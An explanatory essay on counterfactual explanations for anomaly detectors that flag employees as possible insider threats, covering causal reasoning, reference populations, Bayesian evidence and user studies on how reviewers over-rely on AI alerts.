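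Robustness may also be unfair to people in unusual jobs. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) ran 7,020 experiments on 39 datasets. In each one, they generated advice for people a model had refused, trained new models on fresh data, and counted how much of the advice still worked. Advice that survived more often tended to move people towards regions of the data where favourable outcomes dominate, and these regions mostly reflect the majority's behaviour. Some methods kept pushing people further towards those regions even after all the advice had survived. More robust advice also generally went with larger differences between groups in the effort required to follow it.

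Nobody seems to have repeated this with anomaly detectors, but the same pressure could apply to them. For example, the safest counterfactual for a systems administrator in a company of mostly sales staff may be a month of typical salesperson activity.

Ganesh and colleagues propose that the model's owner share the burden. If a random retrained model honours a piece of advice with probability *p*, then at least one of *k* such models does so with probability

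1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

With *p* = 0.6 and three models, this probability is 94%. The owner can deploy a model under which the advice still works, and the person doesn't have to make a larger change. But the formula covers one person at a time, while the owner deploys one model for everybody. In the experiments, choosing the best of 10 or 100 models raised the share of advice that still worked, but not always to 100%.

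### Fixing the method beforehand

Hinns and colleagues recommend settling the procedure before anyone sees the results. The provider would disclose the method, the ranking, the random seeds and the computing budget, and regulators would agree on standards for each field. The disclosure adds almost nothing to what the reviewer reads, since the details can go in a separate record. Settling the procedure in advance also limits cherry-picking without requiring an auditor to detect it afterwards.

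A fixed procedure can still be a bad one. If the company breaks ties by taking columns in alphabetical order, "files" and "nights" come before "status". The contractor's explanation will be about files and won't mention status, even though nobody chose to leave it out.

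## From a changed prediction to a judgement of conduct

Suppose a reviewer opens the alert about the evening session in which a worker copied two files to a USB drive. The software reports, correctly, that the detector would not have flagged the session without the two copies. From there, an accusation is only a few steps away:

1. Without these entries, the alert would not have fired.
2. So the alert depended on these entries.
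3. So these entries were abnormal.
4. So these entries were the worker's wrongdoing.

Lines 1 and 2 describe the detector, line 3 compares the worker with other people, and line 4 is about rules and motives, though each line sounds almost like a restatement of the one before.

### If the entries had been missing

One run of the detector can confirm line 1 as a statement about a changed record, but it can't show what would have happened if the worker had acted differently. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) illustrates the difference with a lender that approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings comes to $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the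 applicant's savings, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The applicant therefore needs a raise of only $10,000, not the $25,000 given by the salary counterfactual.

The change can also have less effect than the explanation implies. In another of their examples, moving a rice field uphill also cools it, so the predicted harvest may stay the same. The same can happen in the two-column detector to the worker with 150 files and 4 nights. Suppose the worker had reports to finish and would have copied 25 files to take home for each night not logged in. Two fewer nights would have meant 50 more files, and the score would still have been 200/50 + 2/2 = 5. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing the listed features alone is guaranteed to produce the described record only if no other feature depends on them.

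Their criticism applies to advice for the future, so a reviewer who wants to know what the detector responded to last month can use the edited record as it is.

Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions on which the usefulness of such explanations rests. They wrote mainly about loans, but each assumption can also fail in staff monitoring:

- **A change in a feature corresponds to an action.** People can raise their income by changing jobs, getting a raise or working more hours. Similarly, 150 copied files could come from the account's owner, an automatic backup or a colleague at an unlocked computer.
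- **The training data show which changes are equally large.** One extra night and 20 extra files may be equally unusual, but that doesn't make them equally suspicious.
- **Other parts of the person's life don't matter.** Someone may log in at night because they look after a relative during the day.
- **The model is stable, has two outcomes and responds in one direction.** The local outlier factor example broke the last condition, because copying more would have cleared the alert. Many systems also rank alerts, so a change that doesn't clear an alert may still move it to the bottom of the queue.

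### One entry or two

Lawyers call the test in line 1 the but-for test: but for this event, the outcome would not have occurred. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) shows where it fails, using a forest fire that follows both a lightning strike and a dropped match. If the fire needed both, each passes the test, because removing either would have prevented the fire. If either was enough on its own, which is called overdetermination, neither passes, because the other would still have caused the fire.

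Alerts can follow both patterns. In the table, a detector adds up points and flags any session that scores above 4. The rest of the session is worth 2 points.

| Pattern | Points for a USB copy | Points for a web upload | Full session | Without the copy | Without the upload | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either entry is enough | 3 | 3 | 8, flagged | 5, flagged | 5, flagged | 2 |
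| Both entries are needed | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5, flagged | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

A search for the fewest deletions that clear an alert lists both entries when either is enough to trigger it, and only one when both are needed. If the search lists two entries, either would have kept the alert in place on its own, although a reader could easily assume that the detector needed the combination. If it lists only one, an unlisted entry may have been just as necessary, so the listed entry should not be taken as the whole reason. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* points out that the but-for test shows that a feature was necessary, not that it was sufficient.

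*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) argues that when two causes were both needed, the better one to mention can depend on the listener's decision. A reviewer deciding whose files to open needs to hear about the copy, while one deciding whether to check the web proxy needs to hear about the upload. A search that counts deletions doesn't take the reviewer's decision into account.

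A related problem arises when an alert depends on a count. Suppose a worker copied 40 files and the detector would have accepted 12. A method that deletes log entries has to remove 28 of the 40 copies, and there are about 5.6 billion ways to choose them. The alert depended on how many files the worker copied, not on the particular 28 in the explanation. If only one file was confidential, it may be among the 12 that the explanation leaves out.

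Halpern defines a cause as the smallest set of facts that would have had to change together to change the outcome, where other facts can be held at their actual values. When either the lightning or the match was enough to start the fire, the two together are the cause, and each is part of it. *Beyond But-for Test* (2026) applies this definition to networks of arguments that attack and defend each other. If two arguments each suffice to defend a third, neither passes the but-for test, but Halpern's definition still gives an explanation.

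Holding facts fixed matters most when one cause prevents another from acting. In an example from *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), Alice has bad credit, but the lender refuses her because she is a woman, so she never fails a credit check. A man with her credit would have failed the check and been refused too, so changing only her sex doesn't change the outcome. Her sex shows up as a cause when we also hold fixed the fact that no check was failed. An alert system that checks rules in order and stops at the first match works the same way. A reviewer can't tell which rule fired by editing records and watching for alerts, and so needs the system's log of it.

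With these corrections, line 2 becomes "the alert depended on this set of entries, given the rest of the record". This claim is weaker than the original, but a reviewer can defend it.

### Abnormal compared with whom?

Changing an entry can clear an alert even when that entry is not unusual. Suppose the typical member of a team copies 100 files and logs in on 2 nights, with median absolute deviations of 20 files and 1 night. A colleague with 175 files and 2 nights scores 3.5 + 1 = 4.5 on the two-column detector. Either 25 fewer files or 1 fewer night would clear the alert, and the change in nights is smaller (1 median absolute deviation, against 1.25 for files). The reviewer therefore reads about night logins, although this person logs in on as many nights as the typical team member.

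Barocas and colleagues contrast counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that US lenders must give when they refuse credit. One officially suggested way to identify these reasons is to find where the applicant falls furthest below the average applicant. For this alert, a comparison with the typical colleague would pick out files, which add 1.5 points more than usual, while nights add nothing extra. Unlike the counterfactual, this comparison answers the question in line 3.

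But a comparison with the average depends on whose average it is. Here are three innocent workers and the number of nights they logged in this month:

| Worker | Nights | Usual in the company | Usual in the worker's job | Usual for this worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has just moved from payroll to server support | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Has always worked nights in a daytime team | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Is covering the night shift of a sick colleague | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

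A worker who has changed jobs, one who always works nights and one who is covering for a sick colleague all look abnormal compared with the company as a whole. The worker who changed jobs looks normal compared with others in the same job, and the night worker looks normal compared with their own past. The worker who is covering still looks abnormal in both comparisons. They should be compared with the sick colleague's usual month, but a reviewer would have to see the rota to know that. Comparing workers with their own past can also hide misconduct, because an insider who has copied files every night for a year will look normal.

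Whether line 3 is true can therefore depend on the reference population. A reference population can also be built into the detector, so the score may partly reflect who the worker is. Any explanation that describes an entry as abnormal should include the reference population used, and a reviewer should compare the entry with at least one other.

Even a good comparison shows only that something is rare. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, point out that "normal" can mean common or proper, and that people easily slide from one meaning to the other. Their example is the schools that forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, as though the majority's habit were a rule. A reviewer who treats "few people here work at night" as a reason to disapprove of night work makes the same mistake.

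Comparisons are harder still when they involve social categories. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, discuss the statement "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan". Evaluating it requires imagining Nora with a different race and everything else unchanged. They argue that this treats race as a separable physical trait, a view they consider scientifically outdated. If race is instead a social position shaped by history and power, it is unclear what would stay the same if Nora's race changed. They add that deciding which people or situations count as similar is a value judgement, which designers should state and justify.

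Changing an entry in a race or sex column requires no theory of race or sex, and if the output changes, the detector used that column. But this test covers only that column. Suppose many of a company's late logins come from parents who look after children in the afternoon, and most of these parents are women. Changing "female" to "male" in a record leaves the late logins in place, so the alert may remain. That result would not show that women and men are equally likely to be flagged.

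### Rare, forbidden or meant to harm

Rarity, rule-breaking and intent to harm can each occur without the others:

| Activity | Rare? | Against the rules? | Meant to harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer restores lost data at midnight | Yes | No | No |
| A whole team shares one password to save time | No | Yes | No |
| A new employee backs up work to a private account, unaware of the policy | Yes | Yes | No |
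| A salesperson reads customer records as usual, planning to pass them to a competitor | No | Not yet | Yes |

An anomaly detector measures, at best, the first of these. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual describes only what the model "believes", which need not reflect reality. They give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. Even if this trust would vanish had the person been born in June, that is no evidence about whether the person is trustworthy.

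Angdembay distinguishes three levels of support for an explanation. At the first, a feature is associated with incidents. At the second, the model depends on that feature. At the third, this dependence is also specific to the behaviour in question and holds up in the comparisons declared for it. Even the third level does not show that the feature represents malicious intent.

The best evidence for going from line 3 to line 4 is CFDet's 99% precision on the CERT data, but that experiment included almost no false alarms. In the company from the first section, 40 of the 44 flagged workers are innocent. Even if a method picked out only malicious entries for the 4 insiders, just 4 of its 44 explanations would identify actual wrongdoing.

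The argument therefore fails at two steps. The step from line 2 to line 3 moves from a claim about the detector to a claim about the worker, which a suitable reference population can sometimes justify. The log can't justify the step from line 3 to line 4, because it usually contains neither the rules nor the worker's reasons.

### What an explanation adds to a 9% chance

A reviewer might accept all this and still feel that an alert with an explanation is stronger evidence than one without. Bayes' rule makes it possible to check:

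odds of guilt afterwards = odds before × (probability of the evidence if guilty / probability of the evidence if innocent)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Among the 44 flagged workers, the odds of guilt are 4 to 40, a probability of about 9%. If a method returns a counterfactual for every alert, the probability of getting one is 1 for guilty and innocent workers alike, so the ratio is 1 and the probability of guilt stays at about 9%.

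Even when a method sometimes fails to produce a counterfactual, getting one barely changes the estimated chance of guilt. If the success rates that Sulem and colleagues reported for time series held for staff alerts, a counterfactual from ICE would lower that estimate from 9% to 7%, and one from DPE would raise it to just under 10%.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation computed from a record and the model's output can't improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who already has both, because it contains no new information. Real reviewers overlook things, so an explanation can still help them. In the paper's chest X-ray example, the most similar case with a different prediction was more informative about disease than feature attributions were, but both were much less informative than the full record.

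The behaviour an alert depended on can be evidence of wrongdoing. If malicious insiders' alerts depend on USB copying more often than innocent workers' alerts do, then learning that an alert depended on USB copying should raise the odds that the worker is malicious. But reviewers can learn those frequencies only from past investigations, not from the log, and few companies have confirmed enough cases to estimate them.

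More often, the content is useful because it shows the reviewer what to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. If software draws a path out of a maze, anyone can check the answer by following the path. An explanation that lists a file, a time and a drive similarly gives a reviewer details to check.

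Suppose the reviewer checks whether a manager authorised the copying. Assume that authorisation is missing for 90% of insiders and for 10% of innocent flagged workers, because managers sometimes forget the paperwork. The likelihood ratio for a missing authorisation is then 0.9/0.1 = 9.

| Result of the check | Insiders | Innocent workers | Chance of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authorisation | 3.6 | 4 | 47% |
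| Authorisation found | 0.4 | 36 | 1% |

The check greatly raises or lowers the chance of guilt, but a missing authorisation still raises it only to 47%, so the worker is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. A second check with the same likelihood ratio would raise 47% to 89%, but only if it was independent of the first. A manager who forgot to record a permission may also have forgotten giving it, so asking that manager adds less. The fact that the copying happened late at night may add nothing, because the detector may already have taken the time into account.

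### When a counterfactual clears someone

A counterfactual can support only the two lines of the argument that concern the detector. Those two are enough to show that an alert had a bad basis, but an accusation needs all four. Wachter and colleagues accordingly list providing grounds to contest a decision among the main purposes of an explanation.

For the worker whose two daytime sessions were logged as night sessions because a clock was wrong, the counterfactual "two fewer nights" points the reviewer to those sessions, and the corrected record raises no alert. The worker now belongs with the company's 3,956 unflagged workers, one of whom is an insider. The chance that the worker is an insider falls from 9% to about 0.03%, as long as insiders are no more likely than others to have a wrong clock.

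Some experimental evidence supports using explanations this way. In *Explaining Models* (2019), people rated the fairness of a model's predictions. Explanations of individual cases exposed the cases that bias had affected better than general descriptions of the model did. The difference was largest for explanations that described how changing the case would change the prediction.

However, a bad reason for an alert does not prove that the worker is innocent. Fok and Weld note that an invalid path through a maze doesn't rule out a valid one. The contractor from earlier would not have triggered the alert if they had been a permanent employee, which is a good reason to question how the detector treats contractors. But two fewer nights would also have cleared the alert, and the reviewer still doesn't know what happened on those nights.

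A counterfactual can also omit the reason that would have helped, as when the contractor's reviewer sees only "two fewer nights". Barocas and colleagues warn that such explanations may lead people to believe they had control over the outcome.

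## How reviewers rely on counterfactual explanations

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, define over-reliance as accepting wrong outputs, under-reliance as rejecting correct ones, and appropriate reliance as accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer at the company from the first section can either escalate each of the 44 alerts to a full investigation or dismiss it. Only 4 of the alerts are about insiders, so a reviewer who escalates all 44 over-relies on the detector in 40 cases, while one who dismisses them all under-relies on it in 4.

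Accuracy alone can't show whether someone relies on a detector appropriately, because the reviewer who dismisses everything is right 91% of the time. In many experiments, participants judge each case themselves, then see the AI's output and can revise their judgement. Researchers can then count how often people abandon a correct judgement for a wrong output, and how often they correct a wrong judgement after seeing a correct output.

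Trust and reliance can also differ. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, define trust as psychological confidence in a system and reliance as practical dependence on it. Questionnaires can measure trust, but measuring reliance requires looking at reviewers' decisions. A company that only surveys its reviewers about a new explanation tool may learn that they like it, but not whether they dismiss more false alarms.

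### Therapists and laypeople

The most direct test of how counterfactuals affect over-reliance comes from medicine. Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, asked seven therapists and ten laypeople to watch videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth, as if drinking. Participants rated how well each patient moved, first alone and then with an AI's rating shown. In one condition, they also saw a chart of the three features that mattered most to the AI. In the other, they saw the same chart plus three counterfactuals in words, such as how much smaller the shoulder and elbow movements would have to be for the AI to give a lower score.

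Each participant judged eight cases per condition, and the AI was wrong in five of them. The table shows how many fewer AI ratings participants accepted when they also had counterfactuals. Each percentage is a share of either all the wrong ratings or all the right ratings that the group saw in one condition.

| Group | Wrong AI ratings | Fewer wrong ratings accepted | Right AI ratings | Fewer right ratings accepted |
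|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 35 | 11 (31%) | 21 | 6 (29%) |
| Laypeople | 50 | 28 (56%) | 30 | 4 (13%) |

The laypeople became more selective, rejecting many more wrong ratings but only a few more right ones. The therapists became more sceptical of the AI whether it was right or wrong. According to the paper's abstract, counterfactuals reduced over-reliance by 21%, but this figure is the overall net gain in correct decisions. Participants accepted 39 fewer wrong ratings but also 10 fewer right ones, a net gain of 29 out of 136 decisions.

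General scepticism improves accuracy when the AI is usually wrong, as it was here and as detectors of rare misconduct usually are when they flag someone. If the company's reviewers changed as the therapists did, they would escalate about 12 fewer of its 40 false alarms and miss one more of its 4 insiders. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the company weighs a wrongful investigation against a missed theft.

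Another measure in the study suggests a smaller effect. Compared with their own first judgements, laypeople's F1 score dropped after they saw a wrong AI rating, by 18 points with the chart alone and by 14 points with counterfactuals. For therapists, the drops were 8.6 and 2.8 points. If counterfactuals had caused the whole difference in the table, the drops with and without them should differ much more. Some of the difference in the table may therefore have existed before participants saw any AI rating, for instance because they found one set of videos easier.

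Participants gave the AI an average trust score of 74 out of 100 with the chart alone and 45 with counterfactuals. The lower score was more realistic, since only 37.5% of the AI's ratings were right. Decisions took an average of 75 seconds with counterfactuals and 57 without. Participants also found the version with counterfactuals less useful and more frustrating, so a company choosing by user satisfaction would probably have picked the chart alone, which led to more mistakes.

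### Single values and ranges

Later work gives less support to ordinary counterfactuals. In the 2026 study by Röber and colleagues, which measured reliance as well as accuracy, 236 participants estimated house prices with an AI's help. They received either no explanation, feature importance scores, single counterfactuals or counterfactual ranges. Only the ranges significantly improved their estimates, but the differences in accuracy between the three types of explanation were not significant.

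In the last round, participants decided whether to use the AI's estimate or their own. Those shown ranges chose the AI's estimate significantly more often than those shown no explanation, but those shown single counterfactuals or importance scores did not. Choosing the AI was mostly sensible, because people tended to make larger errors on their own. But the same willingness to defer would do harm with a detector that is wrong ten times out of eleven.

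The researchers also hid three of the house's ten features in half of these trials. When features were hidden, all groups chose the AI more than half of the time, and the type of explanation no longer made a significant difference. Reviewers of staff alerts often lack information too, since they may not have seen the rota or may not know what a manager has approved. People who lack information may defer to an AI whether or not it gives an explanation.

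None of the groups became significantly better at predicting the AI's output for a new house. People can evidently use an explanation to improve one decision without learning how the model works. Similarly, participants in Kuhl and colleagues' alien-feeding game made better choices but could not say which plants mattered.

### Familiar and unfamiliar work

A reviewer in a central security team may know little about the flagged person's job. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, used two imaginary apps to test how much such knowledge matters. One judged whether a person had drunk too much to drive, and the other whether a chemical was safe to handle. The apps used the same numbers and logic and differed only in their labels, so "units of alcohol" in one became "pH" in the other.

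In four experiments, each with 173 to 186 people, participants first saw 16 cases with an app's decision and an explanation. Some read counterfactuals ("she would have been over the limit if she had drunk more"), and others read causal statements with the same content ("she was under the limit because she drank little"). They then judged 16 new cases without the app's help.

In the first experiment, participants predicted what the app would decide. They rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal statements, but the groups given each type of explanation predicted equally accurately. Participants were more accurate on the familiar topic, alcohol (66% correct), than on the less familiar one, chemicals (56%). Guessing would give 50%.

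In the second experiment, participants imagined that the new cases described themselves and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. The counterfactual group's decisions were more accurate overall, but only because of the safe cases, where they were about 15 percentage points more accurate. In the dangerous cases, they were about 8 points less accurate.

Celar and Byrne suggest that people learn most from explanations that mention the bad outcome, which the counterfactual does in a safe case and the causal statement does in a dangerous one. A simpler reading is that the group given counterfactuals was more willing to go ahead in both kinds of case. The result is unwelcome for alert review under either reading. An alert is the bad outcome and its counterfactual describes the good one, so on Celar and Byrne's account a reviewer might learn more from "flagged because of the many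 copied files" than from "not flagged if there had been fewer".

The last two experiments reversed all of the app's decisions and explanations, so it was always wrong. For alcohol, people's answers matched the app's only 42% to 43% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for chemicals. Participants recognised that the alcohol app was wrong and used their own knowledge instead, but they had little knowledge of chemicals to use. Counterfactuals were no better than causal statements at helping people resist the app's wrong answers.

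These results suggest that a reviewer who knows the flagged person's work is better able to notice a false alarm, whatever form the explanation takes. A company might therefore gain more by showing the alert to a colleague in that person's department than by improving the counterfactual, although the colleague would then learn of the suspicion.

### Reading a cause into a score

A reviewer may correctly use a counterfactual to understand the detector but also take it as information about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested this with an imaginary AI that predicts whether a man earns at least £30,000. They chose nine features, including an advanced degree, an office plant and a rented penthouse. A degree may well raise someone's salary, but a plant surely doesn't, and a penthouse is a result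 of a high salary, not a cause.

The first experiment had 93 participants in three groups. One group was told nothing about an AI, the second was told that an AI had predicted a low salary for Tom, and the third was also given a counterfactual for each feature, for example, that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. All participants then rated how well each feature predicts salary and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it to earn more.

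People who read the counterfactuals gave significantly stronger recommendations than either of the other groups. But they did not consider the features more predictive of salary than people who had seen only the AI's prediction did. The counterfactuals had apparently made the features seem more like causes. The exceptions were the degree and the choice between public and private employers, which people already regarded as causes. The overall effect was small, and a recommendation is only an indirect measure of what someone believes about causes.

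A second experiment with 271 people replicated the finding and tested a remedy. Half read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations and that a correlated factor is not necessarily a cause. Those who saw counterfactuals also read that the explanations described these correlations. With the note, people who saw counterfactuals no longer made significantly stronger recommendations than people who saw only a prediction.

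Reviewers could make a similar mistake about staff. An explanation such as "Fewer night logins and there would have been no alert" might strengthen a reviewer's belief that night work leads to theft, and the reviewer might carry that belief over to the next alert. The participants were laypeople thinking about salaries, so it is uncertain how strongly this would affect trained investigators. Celar and Byrne also cite earlier research in which counterfactuals increased or reduced the blame people assigned for an event, depending on what the counterfactual described.

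### Fraud analysts at work

Professional reviewers have more practice than online volunteers at questioning a score. The best evidence about them comes from two studies of the same three analysts, who review online purchases for fraud when a retailer's model is uncertain. Both studies tested feature attributions, not counterfactuals, but they show how much an experiment's design can affect its results.

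Jesus and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave the analysts real transactions in three stages: first the data alone, then the data with the model's risk score, and finally both with one of three kinds of attribution. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the study under more realistic conditions. Half of the transactions in the first study were fraudulent, while the second used the actual rate of 15% and let analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague, as they would at work. The second study also added fake explanations, which listed either random features or irrelevant ones such as the seconds on a timestamp.

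| Information shown | 2021: correct | 2021: time | 2022: correct | 2022: time | 2022: fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62% | 60 s | 77% | 79 s | 49% |
| With risk score | 51% | 45 s | 82% | 51 s | 49% |
| With score and attributions | 57–60% | 43–50 s | 81–83% | 58–67 s | 38–41% |
| With score and random features | – | – | 83% | 56 s | 39% |
| With score and irrelevant features | – | – | 81% | 62 s | 30% |

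In 2021, the score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and the attributions seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy, though the improvement was not significant. In 2022, the score made them faster and more accurate. Adding the attributions slowed them down without improving their accuracy, and fake explanations did about as well as real ones. The analysts caught a smaller share of fraud with explanations. That difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no reason to think that explanations helped.

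Accuracy is a poor measure here because, with 15% fraud, an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than the study's analysts were in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also calculated how much revenue the retailer would lose through wrong decisions, based on the price of each purchase and the different costs of the two kinds of error. On this measure, neither the score nor the explanations made a significant difference.

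The analysts said they were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions with real attributions, compared with 24% with the score alone. They still passed about as many cases to a senior colleague. They rated the random and irrelevant explanations much lower than the real ones, but neither kind improved their decisions.

Three analysts are a small sample, and they went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice may account for some of the differences. By the end they may also have learned to ignore the explanations, as Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest.

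### Security alerts

Two recent experiments included counterfactuals for security alerts. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) asked 12 security analysts and 12 students to sort simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives. Each person judged four alerts with each of four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct | Time per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
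|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence display with optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

The counterfactuals described what would have lowered an alert's priority, and some had sliders for trying other values. People gave significantly more correct answers with them than with either a confidence display or a written reason alone. But showing those two simpler explanations together worked at least as well and took less effort.

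These results warrant caution. With 24 people and four alerts each, the difference between 71% and 78% is about 7 decisions out of 96. Rajhans, who works for a security company, did not test a version without explanations, so even the best result may be no improvement on a plain alert. The paper also doesn't separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, so it can't show whether the analysts over-relied on the AI. Its measure of "trust calibration" comes from a questionnaire about trust, and higher trust isn't necessarily better calibrated.

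*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) measured over-reliance directly. Its 57 participants, who had some experience of AI, each judged the same 20 alerts about attacks on drones. The AI was right about 14 of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict. The second could also explore explanations on a dashboard, including counterfactuals, feature attributions and a tool for trying other values. The third got the same kinds of explanation from a chatbot.

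| Measure | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to a correct verdict after a wrong first judgement | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a correct first judgement when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final decisions correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Explanations improved accuracy, but mainly by making people agree with an AI that was usually right. Someone who accepted every AI verdict would have been right 70% of the time, almost as often as the people who used the chatbot. When the chatbot users were initially right and the AI was wrong, they nearly always changed their minds.

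The same habit would be harmful where misconduct is rare. Suppose reviewers at first rightly dismiss 30 false alarms about staff. At the rates in the table, they would still dismiss 17 with no explanation, 9 after using the dashboard and 3 after asking the chatbot. Real reviewers who know that most alerts are false would probably be more careful, so these numbers only illustrate the risk. The study can't show how much the counterfactuals contributed to this habit, because participants received them with other explanations.

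People were much less likely to stand by a correct judgement with the chatbot than with the dashboard, but their average trust ratings in the questionnaires were almost the same (4.23 for the chatbot and 4.20 for the dashboard).

None of these studies tested counterfactuals on alerts about employees. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that there is little research on how the design of such displays affects security analysts' decisions. Alerts about employees also differ from attacks on drones in ways that could matter. A reviewer may know or dislike the flagged person, a wrong decision can damage someone's career, and people may not learn for months, if ever, whether an alert was right.

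### Two accounts of over-reliance

One account of these results is that people treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, so they accept its answer without examining the reasons it gives. If so, explanations tend to increase over-reliance, and better-written ones may increase it more.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue instead that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain, and that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking much easier. They believe earlier experiments often found no benefit because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

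The idea can be written as a simple rule. A reviewer checks an alert if

*q* × *L* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that accepting the alert is a mistake, *L* is what that mistake would cost the reviewer, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose *q* is 0.3 and the mistake would cost the reviewer 20 minutes of extra work. Checking is then worthwhile if it takes less than 6 minutes. An explanation that cuts the time from 10 minutes to 3 will change what the reviewer does, but one that cuts it from 10 to 8 won't. If checking took only 4 minutes to begin with, the reviewer would have done it anyway.

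Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance on harder mazes but made no difference on easy ones. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced it more, and so did higher payments for correct answers. In the last study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand or that came with hard mazes.

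With staff alerts, the innocent worker bears most of the harm from a mistaken investigation, so *L* may be small for the reviewer even when *q* is above 90%. If a mistake would lose the reviewer only 2 minutes, a 3-minute check isn't worth the effort. Employers could raise *L* by auditing a sample of escalated alerts and holding reviewers accountable for skipped checks.

Neither account fits all the evidence. The fraud analysts' confidence did not rise when they saw random or irrelevant explanations, so merely having an explanation was not enough to impress them. The chatbot fits both accounts, since its fluent summaries may have seemed competent and also made accepting an answer easier than examining the data. Counterfactuals slowed the therapists and laypeople, who nonetheless accepted fewer wrong ratings. Lee and Chew expected this because they thought that considering how to change an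 AI's output would make people examine it more critically, which is closer to making people think harder than to making checking easy.

Maze experiments may also overstate how much explanations help. Participants can check an answer by following the path through the maze, but reviewers who run a counterfactual through a detector do not learn whether the alert was right. A counterfactual reduces over-reliance in the way Vasconcelos and colleagues describe only if it speeds up the reviewer's own enquiries, for instance by linking to the relevant files and approval records.

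### Judging first and slowing down

A common recommendation is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's output. This forces them to think about the case and leaves a record of when they changed their minds. But participants in the studies of stroke patients and drone alerts did this, and many still switched to wrong answers. Everyone in these studies judged first, so they can't show how much it helped.

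Having reviewers make their own judgment first is a cognitive forcing function, a design feature that makes people stop and think. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which several such functions reduced over-reliance but also made people less likely to accept correct outputs. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

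A more selective approach is to intervene only when someone is likely to make a mistake. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems, making their own judgment before seeing a simulated AI's answer. After every problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

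When doctors initially disagreed with the AI, their trust in it strongly affected whether they accepted its diagnosis. In these cases, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower, and rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then added a counter-explanation whenever trust was above 8. It gave one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong, such as another illness that could fit the symptoms. At this level of trust, over-reliance fell by 10% to 23% and accuracy rose by 8% to 20%, depending on the task. Over-reliance and under-reliance combined also fell, so people were not just rejecting more of the AI's answers regardless of whether they were right.

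Counter-explanations worked less well when the AI showed them every time. When an overconfident AI did this, people whose trust was high did worse than people who received no counter-explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people stop examining counter-explanations closely if they always see them.

A forced 10-second pause also reduced mistakes when trust was high, at least for the science questions. It needs no extra text, so it is easy to add to a review tool. When trust was low, showing "AI is thinking" for 10 seconds to make the AI seem more careful had little effect.

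For staff alerts, a counter-explanation might list innocent reasons for the activity, such as a recent change of job or an approved backup. However, the method depends on knowing when trust is too high. Participants reported their trust after every problem, and the researchers could not infer it accurately enough from behaviour alone. The researchers also told participants immediately whether the AI had been right. Reviewers rarely get such feedback, so their trust may depend on how convincing the alerts look.

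### Warnings

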